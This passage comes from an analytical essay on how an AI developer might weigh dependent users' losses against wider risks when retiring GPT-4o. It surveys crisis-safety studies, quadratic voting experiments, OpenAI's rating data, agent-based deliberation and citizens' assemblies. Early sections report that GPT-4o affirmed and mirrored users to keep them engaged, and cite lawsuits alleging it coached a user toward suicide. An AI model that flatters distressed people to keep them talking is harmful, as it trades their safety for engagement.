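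This is decent evidence that GPT-4o was less safe for people in a crisis. I'd put less weight on the finding about empathy.

All three models averaged close to 9 out of 10, which leaves little room for a difference to show. The scoring system belongs to the first author's company, and Keeman and Keeman have not yet compared its scores with those of human clinicians. They also tested GPT-5-mini rather than GPT-5.2, the model most users had moved to by January. Users who noticed a change in manner may have been right, even if "empathy" was the wrong word for it.

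*Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that in OpenAI's own tests, clinicians found 42% fewer undesirable answers from an updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o in conversations that suggested emotional reliance. OpenAI trains its models to steer such users gently towards other people. OpenAI can see this as progress, but a user who wanted the chatbot's company could easily experience it as rejection.

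### Estimates of attachment and distress

In the same October 2025 publication, OpenAI estimated what percentage of its weekly users showed signs of attachment or distress. Platformer converted the percentages into numbers of people, using a total of 800 million weekly users.

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People |
|---|---|---|
| Possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
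| Explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |

Some people show more than one of these signs, so the rows can't be added together. The estimates also don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress, since in any group of 800 million people, some will be in crisis in a given week.

OpenAI warns that its detection methods produce false positives, which matter a great deal when a condition is rare. Suppose that 800,000 users are attached in a worrying way, and that the system catches 80% of them, or 640,000. If it also wrongly flags 0.07% of everyone else, that adds about 560,000 people. The total would be 1.2 million, or 0.15% of users, and nearly half would be false positives. The system can also miss people because, as OpenAI says elsewhere, signs of risk can be subtle, spread over many messages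 or buried in ordinary conversation.

More recent figures are much higher, but mostly concern young people. The psychologist Mitch Prinstein surveyed more than 2,000 middle schoolers in one American state and found that two to four in every classroom would rather interact with an AI than with another child, according to SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026). In a class of 25, that is 8% to 16%. This criterion is much easier to meet than OpenAI's, which was attachment that may come at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. A developer can make its dependent users look like a tiny fringe or a sizeable minority by changing how it defines dependence.

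### Heavy losses on both sides

A 42-year-old marketer in Arizona told the Wall Street Journal that GPT-4o had talked him out of a suicide attempt, helped him manage chronic pain and led him to repair his relationship with his parents. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o as It Consolidates ChatGPT Models* reports that other users describe the model as an aid for disability, chronic illness or neurodivergence. A former family therapist who was attached to the model feared that removing it could lead to suicides.

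Early in 2026 a California judge consolidated 13 lawsuits against OpenAI. They concern ChatGPT users who killed themselves, attempted suicide or had mental breakdowns, and at least one who killed someone else. One mother alleges that GPT-4o coached her son towards suicide. According to To Vima, lawyers suing OpenAI say their lawsuits pushed it to act, and one of them, Jay Edelson, said the company should have acted faster. OpenAI says it keeps improving how ChatGPT responds to distress.

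The two sides largely agree about what GPT-4o was like. It affirmed people, mirrored their feelings and kept them talking. Attached users say this helped them when nobody else would listen, and the families' lawyers say it kept vulnerable people engaged at the expense of their safety. Altman acknowledged both in October 2025, when he said that some users really loved the model and that it was causing others harm they didn't want. People involved in its training told the Journal that OpenAI had used millions of users' choices between pairs of answers to train updates, so the company had in effect selected for answers that people liked. (Whether dependence that a company helped to create weakens a user's claim is a separate question.)

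In the invented fraud case, dependent users gained from the old model and strangers bore the risk. With GPT-4o, the people who might benefit most and the people in most danger were often alike in being lonely or distressed and talking to the model for hours. Nobody could reliably tell in advance which of them it would help. A developer that gave attached users extra weight because they had more at stake would have to give the same weight to users the model was harming, including some who were fond of it.

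Comparing testimony can't settle whether GPT-4o did more good than harm. There would be grateful survivors and grieving families whether it had prevented a hundred suicides and contributed to ten, or the reverse. The Human Line Project, a victim-support group, says that most of the 300 cases of chatbot-related delusion it has collected involve GPT-4o. But GPT-4o was the default model of the most popular chatbot for well over a year, so it would probably feature in most cases even if it were no more dangerous than its rivals. A court can decide whether OpenAI is responsible for a particular death, but it won't try to assess the model's overall effect.

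### Typical users, welfare and considered wishes

Most people use ChatGPT for more ordinary purposes. Practical advice made up 28.1% of requests and writing 21%, according to OpenAI data described in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026). A typical user probably didn't notice when OpenAI retired GPT-4o, and so didn't post about it or sue.

OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. Those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, according to The New York Times' *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Heavy use may make people lonelier, or lonely people may use the chatbot more. If lonely people use it more, taking it away might leave them worse off.

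The best way to find out would be to follow people after they lose a model. OpenAI could compare individual subscribers, who lost GPT-4o in February 2026, with the business and education customers who kept it until April. The two groups differ in many ways, but a sudden change in only one of them would be informative. Researchers would also have to contact people, with their consent, and ask how they are, because the logs of someone who stops using ChatGPT end the same way whether that person has recovered, moved to another chatbot or come to serious harm.

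Anyone consulting these users would also have to ask them more than once. Most of the posts in both studies come from people who had just lost the model or were about to, and few people can judge a loss well at that moment. A user who begged for GPT-4o in February might be relieved by August that it is gone. Even that relief could be an adaptive preference, meaning that the user stopped wanting the model because it was no longer available.

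## Experiments on measuring how much people care

A company that wants to know how much its users would miss an old model could ask them to rate the model's importance from 1 to 7. But users give up nothing by choosing a high rating, so one who would be mildly annoyed and one who would be devastated may both answer 7. Some researchers have tried to tell such people apart by giving them a limited number of credits to vote with, usually through quadratic voting, in which casting v votes on an issue uses v² credits. The most useful experiments then check whether the answers predict what people do.

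### Rating scales and vote budgets compared

In *Quadratic voting in the wild* (2017), Quarfoot, von Kohorn and colleagues surveyed 3,198 registered American voters about ten policies, including background checks for gun buyers and a ban on abortion. They randomly assigned 1,095 people to a seven-point rating scale and 1,048 to quadratic voting with 100 credits. The other 1,055 used both.

Of the people who both rated the ten policies and voted on them, 13.1% gave the strongest rating to at least eight, but only 7.2% cast three or more votes on at least eight. They had enough credits to do so, since three votes on all ten policies would have used only 90.

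At the end of the survey, people could tick the issues on which they wanted information about how to take action. They ticked a policy 42.3% of the time when they had given it the highest rating in favour, and 42.8% of the time when they had cast three or more votes for it under quadratic voting. But people who cast only three votes ticked it less often than those who cast more, so quadratic voting distinguished between people whom the rating scale grouped together. However, ticking a box is a weak sign that someone will act, and a company called Collective Decision Engines had designed both survey tools.

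In *I Can Show What I Really Like*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2021) used money to test how much people care. They ran two randomized experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. One experiment asked which public causes deserved more government spending, and the other asked what mattered most when watching a video. Participants then decided how much of a possible $35 lottery prize they would give up for each cause or each aspect of the video. Their votes matched these decisions more closely than ratings did, as long as they had enough credits to vote with. According to the same research group's summary, *In a nutshell* (Crowd Dynamics Lab, 2022), medium and large credit budgets worked better than small ones.

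*Who cares?* (Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten, 2024) provides the strongest evidence. Its 3,551 respondents came from a panel designed to represent American adults. Each gave opinions on ten policies using one of three methods: a rating scale, a rating scale plus a question about how important the issue was to them personally, or quadratic voting with 100 credits. Respondents could then promise part of a $100 lottery prize to a group campaigning for or against gun control or immigration. Four months later, 1,569 of them took part again and could write to senators about real bills on abortion and the minimum wage, or take money from a stranger who had supported a cause they disliked.

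Quadratic votes predicted donations better than ratings did. On the later tasks, the link between answers and behaviour was at least twice as strong for quadratic votes as for ratings, although the smaller sample made these estimates less certain. The importance question seemed to help a little, but Cavaillé and colleagues couldn't distinguish its results from those of the plain rating scale, or rule out that it did as well as quadratic voting on the later tasks.

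The donations were a real test, but little money was at stake. With 40 prizes for about 4,000 people, each had a 1% chance of winning, so promising $50 cost about 50 cents on average. The researchers later discovered that their funding rules prohibited political donations, so they paid the winners in full, but respondents didn't know this when they chose. Writing to a senator takes more effort, but is still much easier than campaigning for months to save a chatbot.

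### What a budget does to exaggeration

In preliminary results from a third experiment, Crowd Dynamics Lab found that votes predicted donations better than ratings did only when people had a limited budget and each additional vote cost more than the last. The need for a budget makes sense, because prices have little effect if nobody can run out of credits. The role of rising prices is less certain, and Cavaillé and colleagues say it still needs testing.

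A budget can also produce misleading answers. Quarfoot and colleagues noticed that surprisingly few people cast zero votes on a policy. They suspected that some people spent leftover credits on issues they had meant to leave neutral. A single vote may therefore be weak evidence that someone cares about an issue.

Quadratic voting also takes more effort. In the experiment by Cavaillé and colleagues, 6% of people assigned to it dropped out, compared with 1% of the others. Quarfoot and colleagues found similar completion rates for quadratic voting and ratings, but voting took people about 30% longer. The effort grows with the number of options, and quadratic ballots have listed 107 bills in Colorado's House of Representatives and 136 proposals at a Taiwanese government hackathon. In *Organize, Then Vote*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to make long ballots easier by having people sort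 the options into positive, neutral and negative before voting. In a laboratory study of 41 people, those who sorted first spent more time on each option and jumped around the list less. This suggests they thought more carefully, but the study was small and doesn't show that their votes were more accurate.

### When the votes decide something

Surveys can reward honesty because little depends on the answers. In an election, people may vote strategically or misjudge how to use their votes. Kaplow and Kominers (2017) argued that social and psychological forces would mostly determine how people used quadratic voting, and that results could differ greatly from what the theory predicts.

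Casella and Sanchez tested this with 647 Californians and four propositions that campaigners were preparing for the state's 2016 ballot. Each person first divided 100 points among the propositions to show how important each one was. About half then voted using storable votes, which gave them one bonus vote, and the rest used a simplified form of quadratic voting. People in the quadratic voting group could cast an ordinary vote on all four propositions or heavier votes on fewer, and if they voted on only one, that vote counted as two ordinary votes. The researchers promised $250 to an organization supporting each proposition that passed.

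Neither system changed the result on any of the four propositions. To see what might happen in other electorates, Casella and Sanchez drew 10,000 random groups from their respondents for each system. A minority won at least one proposition in roughly a third of these simulated elections. Average welfare, measured by the points people had assigned, was somewhat higher than under majority rule, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

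In simulations using the quadratic votes people had actually cast, 36% of the elections with a minority victory produced less welfare than majority rule would have. One reason may be that people concentrated their votes too much. Forty percent put all their votes on one proposition, while the theory recommended this for only 24%. This partly supports Kaplow and Kominers, since real voters departed from the theory in a consistent direction, but not far enough to stop the system from working.

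Politicians may also ignore better information about what people want. In *Does Quadratic Voting for Survey Research Improve Policy-Making and Decision Outcomes?*, Bassetti, Chen and Dias gave city councillors in Brisbane the results of either a rating survey or a quadratic one. The councillors' votes tracked citizens' preferences about equally well in both cases, but the study had about 26 councillors and could have detected only a large difference. Bassetti and colleagues note that councillors may distrust surveys or follow their party's leaders. A developer's managers could have similar reasons to disregard what users say.

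### Ratings without a budget in OpenAI's data

OpenAI's 2025 collective alignment study recorded how strongly participants felt, but did not limit their ratings with a budget. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes how participants rated criteria for a good chatbot answer from −10 to +10. The sign showed whether the model should do or avoid something, and the size of the number showed how much the participant cared. On a question about universal basic income, for example, someone could give +10 to citing evidence from real trials and −10 to hinting that poor people are lazy.

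Each question came with six prepared criteria. After OpenAI removed unclear or irrelevant material, about 15,000 criteria remained for 986 questions, including criteria that participants had added.

Participants could give every criterion +10 or −10. Researchers could later shrink the ratings of people who used only the extremes, but this wouldn't recover what those people cared about most. If someone rates all six criteria at 10, the six remain equal after any rescaling. A limited budget of points would have forced that person to choose between the criteria during the experiment.

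Averaging limits the damage from exaggeration when many people rate the same criterion, but the scoring formula also gives a lot of weight to criteria that only one person rated. A criterion adds the following amount to the score of any answer that satisfies it, before OpenAI converts the total into a share of the highest possible score:

average rating × (number of people who rated it)^(1/4)

Suppose 16 people give a criterion an average rating of 5. The fourth root of 16 is 2, so the criterion is worth 5 × 2 = 10. A participant who writes a new criterion and rates it 10 also creates one worth 10, because nobody else saw or rated participants' own criteria. If one of the 16 instead raises their rating of the shared criterion from 5 to 10, its worth rises by only about 0.6. Someone who understood the formula and wanted more influence would write several criteria and give each the highest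 rating.

Participants had little reason to do this in a research study, but they would have more if OpenAI used the scores to train its models and people knew how the scores worked. Hitzig and colleagues present the data mainly as a tool for research and diagnosis, and warn that using the score as a target could encourage gaming. They also produced a shorter version with up to four compatible, highly rated criteria per question. These criteria count equally, so strength of feeling affects only which ones are included.

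Averages can also hide strong feelings. If half the participants rate a criterion +10 and half rate it −10, its average is zero, the same as for a criterion nobody cares about. A mildly opposed majority can hide a minority's strong feelings too. If one dependent user rates a warm reply +10 and 15 other people rate it −1, the average is about −0.3.

In a follow-up study, 982 people ranked new answers to 140 of the questions. Given two answers, people preferred the one with the higher score a little over 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The ratings therefore help predict which answers people like. But the test didn't ask anyone to give anything up, so it can't show whether one person's 10 reflects stronger feeling than another person's 5.

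### AI agents that argue for people

Discussions let people explain why they care, but few people have time for many of them. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested whether AI agents could take part in people's place. In this Google DeepMind study, an agent interviews a person and then argues for that person's views in a discussion with other agents. Another AI model drafts the group's policy and revises it after each round.

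The researchers first ran 5,947 discussions in which the people were simulated too. Each group divided a budget among four priorities, such as limits on government surveillance and personal ownership of data. The researchers measured an agent's influence by how closely the final budget matched the one its person preferred.

Agents instructed to write longer messages, cooperate less or state their preferences as numbers gained influence. Agents that spoke later also had more influence, as did those built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Instructions to argue more analytically made no significant difference. Exaggerating the numbers helped less than stating them honestly.

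Wordiness is a poor measure of how much someone cares when an agent does the writing. A person who speaks for an hour at a public meeting gives up that hour, but an agent can write 100 words almost as easily as five. The advantage of having a stubborn, talkative agent might disappear if everyone learned to demand one, but people who knew less about AI would lose influence in the meantime. Anthis and colleagues suggest giving agents a limited number of turns to speak, which would work somewhat like a budget of votes, but they haven't tested it.

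They then ran an experiment with 746 Americans, having published their hypotheses in advance. Each participant tried three methods in random order: joining the discussion themselves, sending an agent, and giving their views to a single AI model that wrote the policy alone. Most preferred to take part themselves. Sending an agent closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between using the single model and taking part directly, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness.

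The 68% figure matches the results of a satisfaction questionnaire that people completed after trying each method. Two other measures of satisfaction were less favourable to the agents, according to a calculation from the reported effects. The middle columns give each method's advantage over the single model in standard deviations.

| Measure | Sending an agent | Taking part in person | Share of the gap closed |
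|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction questionnaire | 0.26 | 0.38 | 68% |
| Comparison of all three methods at the end | 0.33 | 0.57 | 58% |
| Satisfaction during the process | 0.08 | 0.20 | 40% |
| Perceived fairness | 0.25 | 0.30 | 82% |

People who took part in person joined four AI agents that played invented people, so the experiment didn't compare agents with an ordinary human discussion. Participants were evenly split when the researchers asked them to imagine that comparison. Some found it hard to keep up with the AI agents, others disliked being absent, and one felt that their own agent had been "steamrolled".

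People also changed their preferred budgets slightly more when they took part in person (15.4 percentage points on average) than when they sent an agent (13.9). This matters if the purpose of a discussion is to let people reconsider. An agent can report what a dependent user felt when she was interviewed, but it can't detect if she changes her mind during the discussion.

### How discussion changes strong opinions

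To find out whether discussion changes opinions, researchers need a comparison group that doesn't take part, because news events or answering the same questions twice could also change people's answers. James Fishkin and colleagues used a comparison group for America in One Room, a 2019 event where more than 500 registered voters spent a long weekend discussing five issues, including immigration and health care. The comparison group answered the same questions without attending. The event's format was similar to that of Meta's Community Forums.

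Participants' opinions on the most divisive proposals converged more than the comparison group's did. For example, Republican participants' support for making undocumented immigrants return home before applying for legal status fell from about 80% to 40%. Participants also became less hostile to the other party. The comparison group makes it unlikely that the news alone caused these changes. But the weekend combined information, expert advice and friendly contact, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered most.

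Strong opinions can therefore change within days, at least on public policy. A developer could reach different conclusions about how much people care depending on whether it measured their feelings just before or just after a discussion. The later measurement isn't better for every purpose. A user who depends on a model might become less angry after hearing why the company must withdraw it, but would still lose the same help with daily life.

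In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether AI could help small groups find common ground. Their system, the Habermas Machine, takes its name from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It worked in several steps:

1. Each member of the group wrote an opinion on a political question.
2. The AI drafted several group statements and predicted how each member would rank them.
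3. The group saw the statements with the most predicted support, ranked them and criticized the winner.
4. The AI wrote revised statements, and the group chose between them.

Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. Text analysis showed that successful statements included dissenting views while respecting the majority's position. The criticism step gave the minority a second chance to influence the wording, which a simple vote would not have done.

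This is encouraging for minorities who are present, but a group usually won't include anyone from a very small minority. If 0.1% of users depend on a model, about one in 200 random groups of five will include one of them. Including an objection in a statement also doesn't determine how much weight the objection gets in a decision.

Later systems handle larger groups in different ways. Anthis and colleagues' agents remove the need for everyone to be present. Sara Fish and colleagues developed generative social choice, which produces a set of statements instead of one, so that each large enough group with similar views has its own. With five statements, a group generally needs to make up about a fifth of the participants to be sure of getting one. A group that made up 0.1% would need a set of about 1,000 statements.

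### From feeling to stakes

Cavaillé and colleagues found a connection between how strongly people felt and how much they stood to gain. On the rating scale, most men and women strongly supported equal pay for equal work, but under quadratic voting, people who cast more votes for it were more likely to be women. People who had just had a child or planned to have one cast more votes for paid parental leave. Similar patterns appeared among gun owners on gun control and among people likely to benefit from a higher minimum wage.

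This is good evidence that a budget can reveal stakes that people know they have, such as a woman's stake in equal pay or a dependent user's stake in the chatbot she talks to every day. A budget can't reveal the stake of someone like the retired man in the fraud example. The experiments measured opinions on familiar political issues, and none tested whether people's votes reflect a small chance of a very large harm.

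Even when people know their stakes in an issue, how many votes they give it depends on what else is on the ballot. With 100 credits, someone who cares only about keeping an old model can give it ten votes. If the company adds three other issues that matter to her just as much, such as privacy, price and safety, she can give each of the four only five votes, even though her stake in the model hasn't changed.

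In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) accept that different groups may deserve different weights at different stages of AI development. They argue that a democratic process should set those weights, for instance a council that deliberates with expert advice. Such a council would need evidence about what people lose, as well as how strongly they feel.

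Following people after they lose access to a model would provide some evidence of whether votes reflect how much they care, especially if they had voted beforehand with a limited number of votes and the developer withdrew the model from randomly chosen groups on different dates. If the people who cast the most votes also suffered the most, votes would be a reasonable guide to how much is at stake for users who depend on the model. To measure the stakes for people exposed to fraud, researchers would have to start with the losses that banks and police record.

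## Evidence from citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly could weigh what dependent users would lose against the risks to everyone else. An assembly is a group of ordinary people, often 100 or more, who hear evidence over several sessions and then make recommendations. Organizers choose the members by lot (sortition), usually with quotas so that the group resembles the population. Political scientists call such groups mini-publics, a term that also covers smaller and shorter versions.

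Governments have asked citizens' assemblies to consider hard questions, including abortion and assisted dying, in which a few people have far more at stake than the rest.

### How organizers choose and run an assembly

Organizers first invite thousands of people at random, but typically only 2% to 5% respond, according to Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021) in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies*. Some groups, such as college graduates, are more likely to accept than others. Organizers therefore set quotas, such as 19 to 21 women on a panel of 40, and draw from the volunteers a panel that meets every quota.

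Quotas usually make it impossible to give every volunteer the same chance of a seat. Suppose 80 of 100 volunteers are graduates, and a panel of ten must have five graduates and five non-graduates. Each graduate has about a 6% chance of a seat (5 in 80), and each non-graduate has a 25% chance (5 in 20).

A badly designed lottery makes the gap much wider than it has to be. Flanigan and colleagues examined ten real assemblies, using as their benchmark an older algorithm that picked members one at a time and avoided people who seemed likely to break a quota later. In one assembly, 1,727 people volunteered for 110 seats, so the average chance of selection was 6.4%, but the algorithm gave the unluckiest volunteer a chance of at most 0.03%.

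The people it excluded had several characteristics that were overrepresented among volunteers. To score each volunteer, Flanigan and colleagues took each of the person's characteristics, divided its share of the volunteers by its share of the seats, and multiplied the results. If graduates make up 60% of volunteers but 30% of seats, and retired people 30% of volunteers but 20% of seats, a retired graduate scores 2 × 1.5 = 3. People with the highest scores consistently had some of the lowest chances of selection. The same kinds of people volunteer every time, so the algorithm would probably have kept excluding them.

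Flanigan and colleagues designed a replacement that makes the lowest chance of selection as high as the quotas allow, then the second lowest, and so on. In the same assembly, it raised the lowest chance to 2.6%. Organizers can also turn the result into a public draw. For an assembly in Michigan, they numbered 1,000 possible panels from 000 to 999 and drew three digits from lottery machines. Every volunteer could see how many of the panels they were on, so those who weren't chosen could check that their chance had been fair.

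*Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) proposes instead to choose among the permitted panels as randomly as possible. Any departure from pure chance then comes from the quotas, which organizers have to justify anyway. The paper also considers how much representation a group should get if no quota protects it. Users who depend on a chatbot would normally have no quota.

Once the panel meets, members usually hear from experts and campaigners, question them, and discuss what they heard at small tables. Facilitators try to stop anyone from dominating. The members then draft recommendations and vote on them. Some people drop out, so organizers also need substitutes. If the only member with a rare experience leaves, most substitutes won't share that experience. *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (Assos, Baharav and colleagues, 2025) treats choosing substitutes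 as a problem in its own right.

### What a lottery does to a very small group

OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users may be emotionally attached to it. If a group makes up a share p of the population, a random assembly of n people has a (1 − p)^n chance of including none of its members. For a share of 0.15% and an assembly of 150, that chance is 0.9985^150, or about 80%.

| Group's share of the population | Chance of no member in an assembly of 150 | Chance of no member in an assembly of 1,000 |
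|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05% | Almost zero |
| 1% | 22% | Under 0.01% |
| 0.15% | 80% | 22% |
| 0.015% | 98% | 86% |

The last row shows the same group of attached users as a share of humanity. They number about 1.2 million, or roughly 0.015%. If a developer moved from an assembly of its users to an assembly of the world, its most attached users would have almost no representation, even in an assembly with 1,000 seats.

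Enlarging an assembly raises the chance of including a small group only slowly. An assembly would need about 2,000 members to have a 95% chance of including at least one person from a group that makes up 0.15% of the population. One member may not be enough, because that person has to speak for everyone in the same position and might not be typical. Even an assembly of 1,000 has only about a 44% chance of including two or more.

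These figures assume that everyone is equally likely to accept. Suppose organizers send 20,000 letters to a developer's users, 3% accept, and they draw 150 members from the 600 volunteers. About 30 letters reach attached users. If attached users accept at the usual rate, about one volunteers and has a one in four chance of a seat. If the topic is the future of their chatbot and 30% of them accept, nine volunteer and about two get seats, roughly ten times their share of users. The lottery could therefore give attached users too many seats or none, depending on how the invitation describes the topic.

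The group's proportional share of 150 seats is less than a quarter of a seat, so organizers setting a quota must round down to zero or up to one. They would also have to ask volunteers how much they rely on a chatbot, and would have no census figure to compare the answers with.

### Seats, testimony and separate sessions

Organizers could reserve ten of the 150 seats for dependent users. As with any reserved seats, the main benefit would be the chance to persuade other members. With tables of ten, ten of the 15 tables could each include a dependent user. If the company chose the ten and picked grateful customers, the other members would hear nothing from people the same chatbot had harmed. A lottery among long-term heavy users would be fairer.

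Testimony reaches every member without changing anyone's voting power. It also suits people who are too ill or distressed to attend several weekends. But witnesses usually leave before members start drafting proposals, so they can't object if members have misunderstood them. Testimony also favours harms that someone can describe from experience. A woman who describes losing her only confidant will probably affect members more than a one in 100,000 chance of losing one's savings. Organizers could reduce this imbalance by inviting past victims of fraud.

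Members of disempowered groups may need to talk among themselves before they can argue well in front of others. Researchers often find that, even in carefully run discussions, white, male, highly educated and professional participants speak more and have more influence. Karpowitz, Raphael and Hammond (2009), in *Deliberative democracy and inequality*, therefore argue that public forums should include separate sessions for disempowered groups. In their case studies, people in such sessions gained political knowledge and trust, considered a range of views, and persuaded outsiders that their deliberations were legitimate. Case studies can show that separate sessions sometimes work but not how often, and like-minded people can also talk one another into more extreme positions.

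*Deliberation within Sectors. Making the Case for Sector Mini publics* (2020) argues that a sector mini-public, which represents one section of the population, can reveal differences within that section that outsiders overlook or deny. A sector mini-public of heavy chatbot users would include people who felt a chatbot had saved them, people a chatbot had harmed, and people who wished they could stop using one.

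A separate session seems the best of these remedies for learning what dependent users would lose and what would reduce the loss. Hutton Ferris and Kniess (2026) argue similarly in *Should We Use Citizens' Assemblies to Make Health Policy?* that officials can often learn more by asking patients directly than by asking a random sample. But a session of dependent users has no standing to accept a risk for strangers. It would make sense to hold that session first, then send several of its members to a general assembly that also hears from fraud victims.

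### Abortion in Ireland

Until 2018, Ireland's constitution gave a fetus a right to life equal to the mother's, and abortion was legal only when her life was in danger. In 2016 the Irish parliament set up an assembly of 99 citizens, chaired by a judge, which spent five weekends on abortion. At the time, more than 3,000 women a year were giving Irish addresses at abortion clinics in England and Wales, or about one Irish adult in a thousand. The members heard recorded accounts from six women with direct experience and presentations from 17 advocacy groups on different sides. The public sent more than 12,000 submissions.

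The members voted 87% against keeping the constitutional ban in full and 64% in favor of making abortion lawful without restriction as to reason, though they disagreed about how late in pregnancy it should be allowed. A parliamentary committee then studied the recommendations and proposed a 12-week limit for such abortions. In May 2018, 66% of voters approved the constitutional change in a referendum, and legislation with the 12-week limit followed.

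The assembly's vote was very close to the country's, although the questions differed. This is some evidence that 99 people can anticipate what an electorate will accept after a long public argument, but not that they changed the electorate's mind. Hutton Ferris and Kniess describe legal abortion as a very popular reform that both major parties had been unwilling to take up. The assembly may have helped mostly by showing politicians that they could safely act.

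Opponents of abortion could object that the fetus had the most at stake but could neither vote nor testify. Advocacy groups spoke for it, as a guardian might speak for future people in a decision about AI. Much of the dispute was about who was most affected, and hearing from affected people didn't settle that question.

### Assisted dying in France

France's convention on the end of life brought together 184 members for 27 days over nine weekends, from December 2022 to April 2023. The quotas covered characteristics such as age, sex, region and education, but not health, and a dying person could hardly have attended so many sessions. Members instead heard from health workers and patients' groups, and some visited palliative care units. Of the members, 76% supported some form of active help to die, and the final report included the minority's reasons for opposing it.

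President Emmanuel Macron promised a bill by the end of summer 2023. The government presented one in April 2024, but it lapsed when he dissolved the National Assembly two months later. The next National Assembly passed a bill in May 2025, more than two years after the convention finished, and sent it to the Senate.

Assisted dying, like the chatbot problem, involves both an obvious, heavy stake and a diffuse risk. A terminally ill person wants help to die, while opponents worry that some old or disabled people, whom nobody can name in advance, will feel pressure to choose death. This risk falls on a narrower group than AI fraud does. An assembly can set conditions, such as medical checks, that reduce the risk without refusing the person who asked. Members considering an old chatbot could likewise look for better fraud filters or a limited extension.

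The comparison is also less encouraging because most adults can imagine dying slowly or facing an unwanted pregnancy in the family, but many can't imagine grieving for a chatbot. Assembly members would depend more on testimony to understand that loss, and they might dismiss it as foolish without having understood it.

### A promise to adopt proposals "without filter"

Three years earlier, Macron had made a more ambitious promise to France's citizens' convention on climate change. He asked its 150 members how to cut the country's greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030, in a spirit of social justice. He said he would send their proposals "without filter" to parliament or a referendum, or put them directly into regulations.

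The organizers took the promise seriously. *“Co-construction” in deliberative democracy* describes a legal group of six experts who helped turn proposals into legal text, so that the president could pass them on unchanged. According to the paper, no earlier citizens' assembly is known to have had such support. Another 19 experts gave technical advice.

In June 2020 the members delivered 149 proposals. Macron rejected three almost at once, including a tax on dividends and a lower speed limit on motorways. The government later weakened or postponed others, and parliament passed a climate law in 2021. The members met in February 2021 and rated the government's treatment of their proposals 3.3 out of 10 on average.

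The government had adopted many of the proposals at least in part, and it had legitimate reasons to reconsider some of the rest. But because it had promised not to filter the proposals, it couldn't present ordinary selection among them as a success. Macron had also promised something he didn't fully control, because a president can't make parliament pass a law. Ireland's government had promised its assembly only a formal response to each recommendation, yet the result on abortion was a change to the constitution.

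A developer's chief executive could easily repeat the French mistake by offering to follow an assembly's decision when investors or regulators could overrule it. It would be better to promise a written answer by a fixed date, and to promise to adopt a choice only if the company can carry it out.

### Assemblies on AI

Taiwan's assembly on fraudulent online advertisements has the clearest connection to a new law. In 2024 the government texted 200,000 random phone numbers to ask what to do about scams made with generative AI. Audrey Tang, then the digital minister, says organizers chose a statistically representative group of 447 people and put them in online groups of ten. AI systems helped facilitate the discussions. Members had to persuade the other nine people in their group before an idea could advance.

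The assembly's ideas included making platforms verify advertisers and share liability for victims' losses. A law passed that July includes both kinds of measure. The government was already under pressure to act on scams, so the law might have looked similar without the assembly, and Tang is describing a project that Tang's own ministry ran. Still, the assembly is a good example of ordinary people deciding how to handle a diffuse risk before most of them had suffered from it. But none of them had to give up anything that mattered to them as much as a chatbot matters to a user who depends on it.

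Other assemblies have had less visible effects. Belgium convened 60 randomly chosen people to discuss AI while it held the European Union's presidency in 2024. European negotiators had agreed the main EU law on AI before the panel reported, so the panel could influence little beyond how the law was applied. Canada's assemblies on democratic expression dealt with AI as part of a wider subject. According to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, they recommended a digital services regulator, an ombudsperson's office and transparency in algorithmic decisions. A later government bill proposed a regulator and an ombudsperson for online harms, but it lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025.

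Some recommendations are too general to test. In Democratic Odyssey's *The Travelling Assembly* (2025), a European pilot assembly asked that AI governance reflect human values, local wisdom, sustainability and social accountability. Almost any company or regulator could claim to agree with these aims. An assembly has more influence if its members must choose between options that someone would have to carry out.

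Organizers of international exercises have reached people in many countries. Democracy Without Borders, which campaigns for global democracy, reports that more than 5,500 citizens in 77 countries discussed the internet's future through the "We, the Internet" project. It also describes a student assembly of nearly 70 people held around the Paris AI summit, which produced proposals but represented students more than the public. Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to include citizen deliberation in global AI governance, published recommendations in July 2026 for the next United Nations dialogue on that subject. In September it was still designing a toolkit for local assemblies.

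### Landemore and Tang's global assembly

In September 2026, Tang and Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale University, proposed a global assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and set the pace of frontier AI independently of companies and governments.

The argument for it comes from the stag hunt, a problem in game theory. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they catch a stag, which is the best outcome for everyone. A hunter who leaves can catch a hare alone, but the others then catch nothing. In the AI version, the stag is a shared slowdown that leaves time to make AI safe, and the hare is the lead that a company or country gets by racing on. The numbers below, which are invented, show how much one developer gains.

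| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer slows down | 4 | 0 |
| Developer races | 3 | 3 |

The developer should slow down if it believes its rival is more than 75% likely to do the same, since 4 × 0.75 = 3. If it has five rivals and needs all of them to slow down, it must be about 94% sure of each, assuming they decide independently. So developers that would all prefer a slowdown may still race because they don't trust one another. Landemore and Tang conclude that the developers need assurance rather than coercion. That requires a way to verify what each company is doing and a witness all sides believe.

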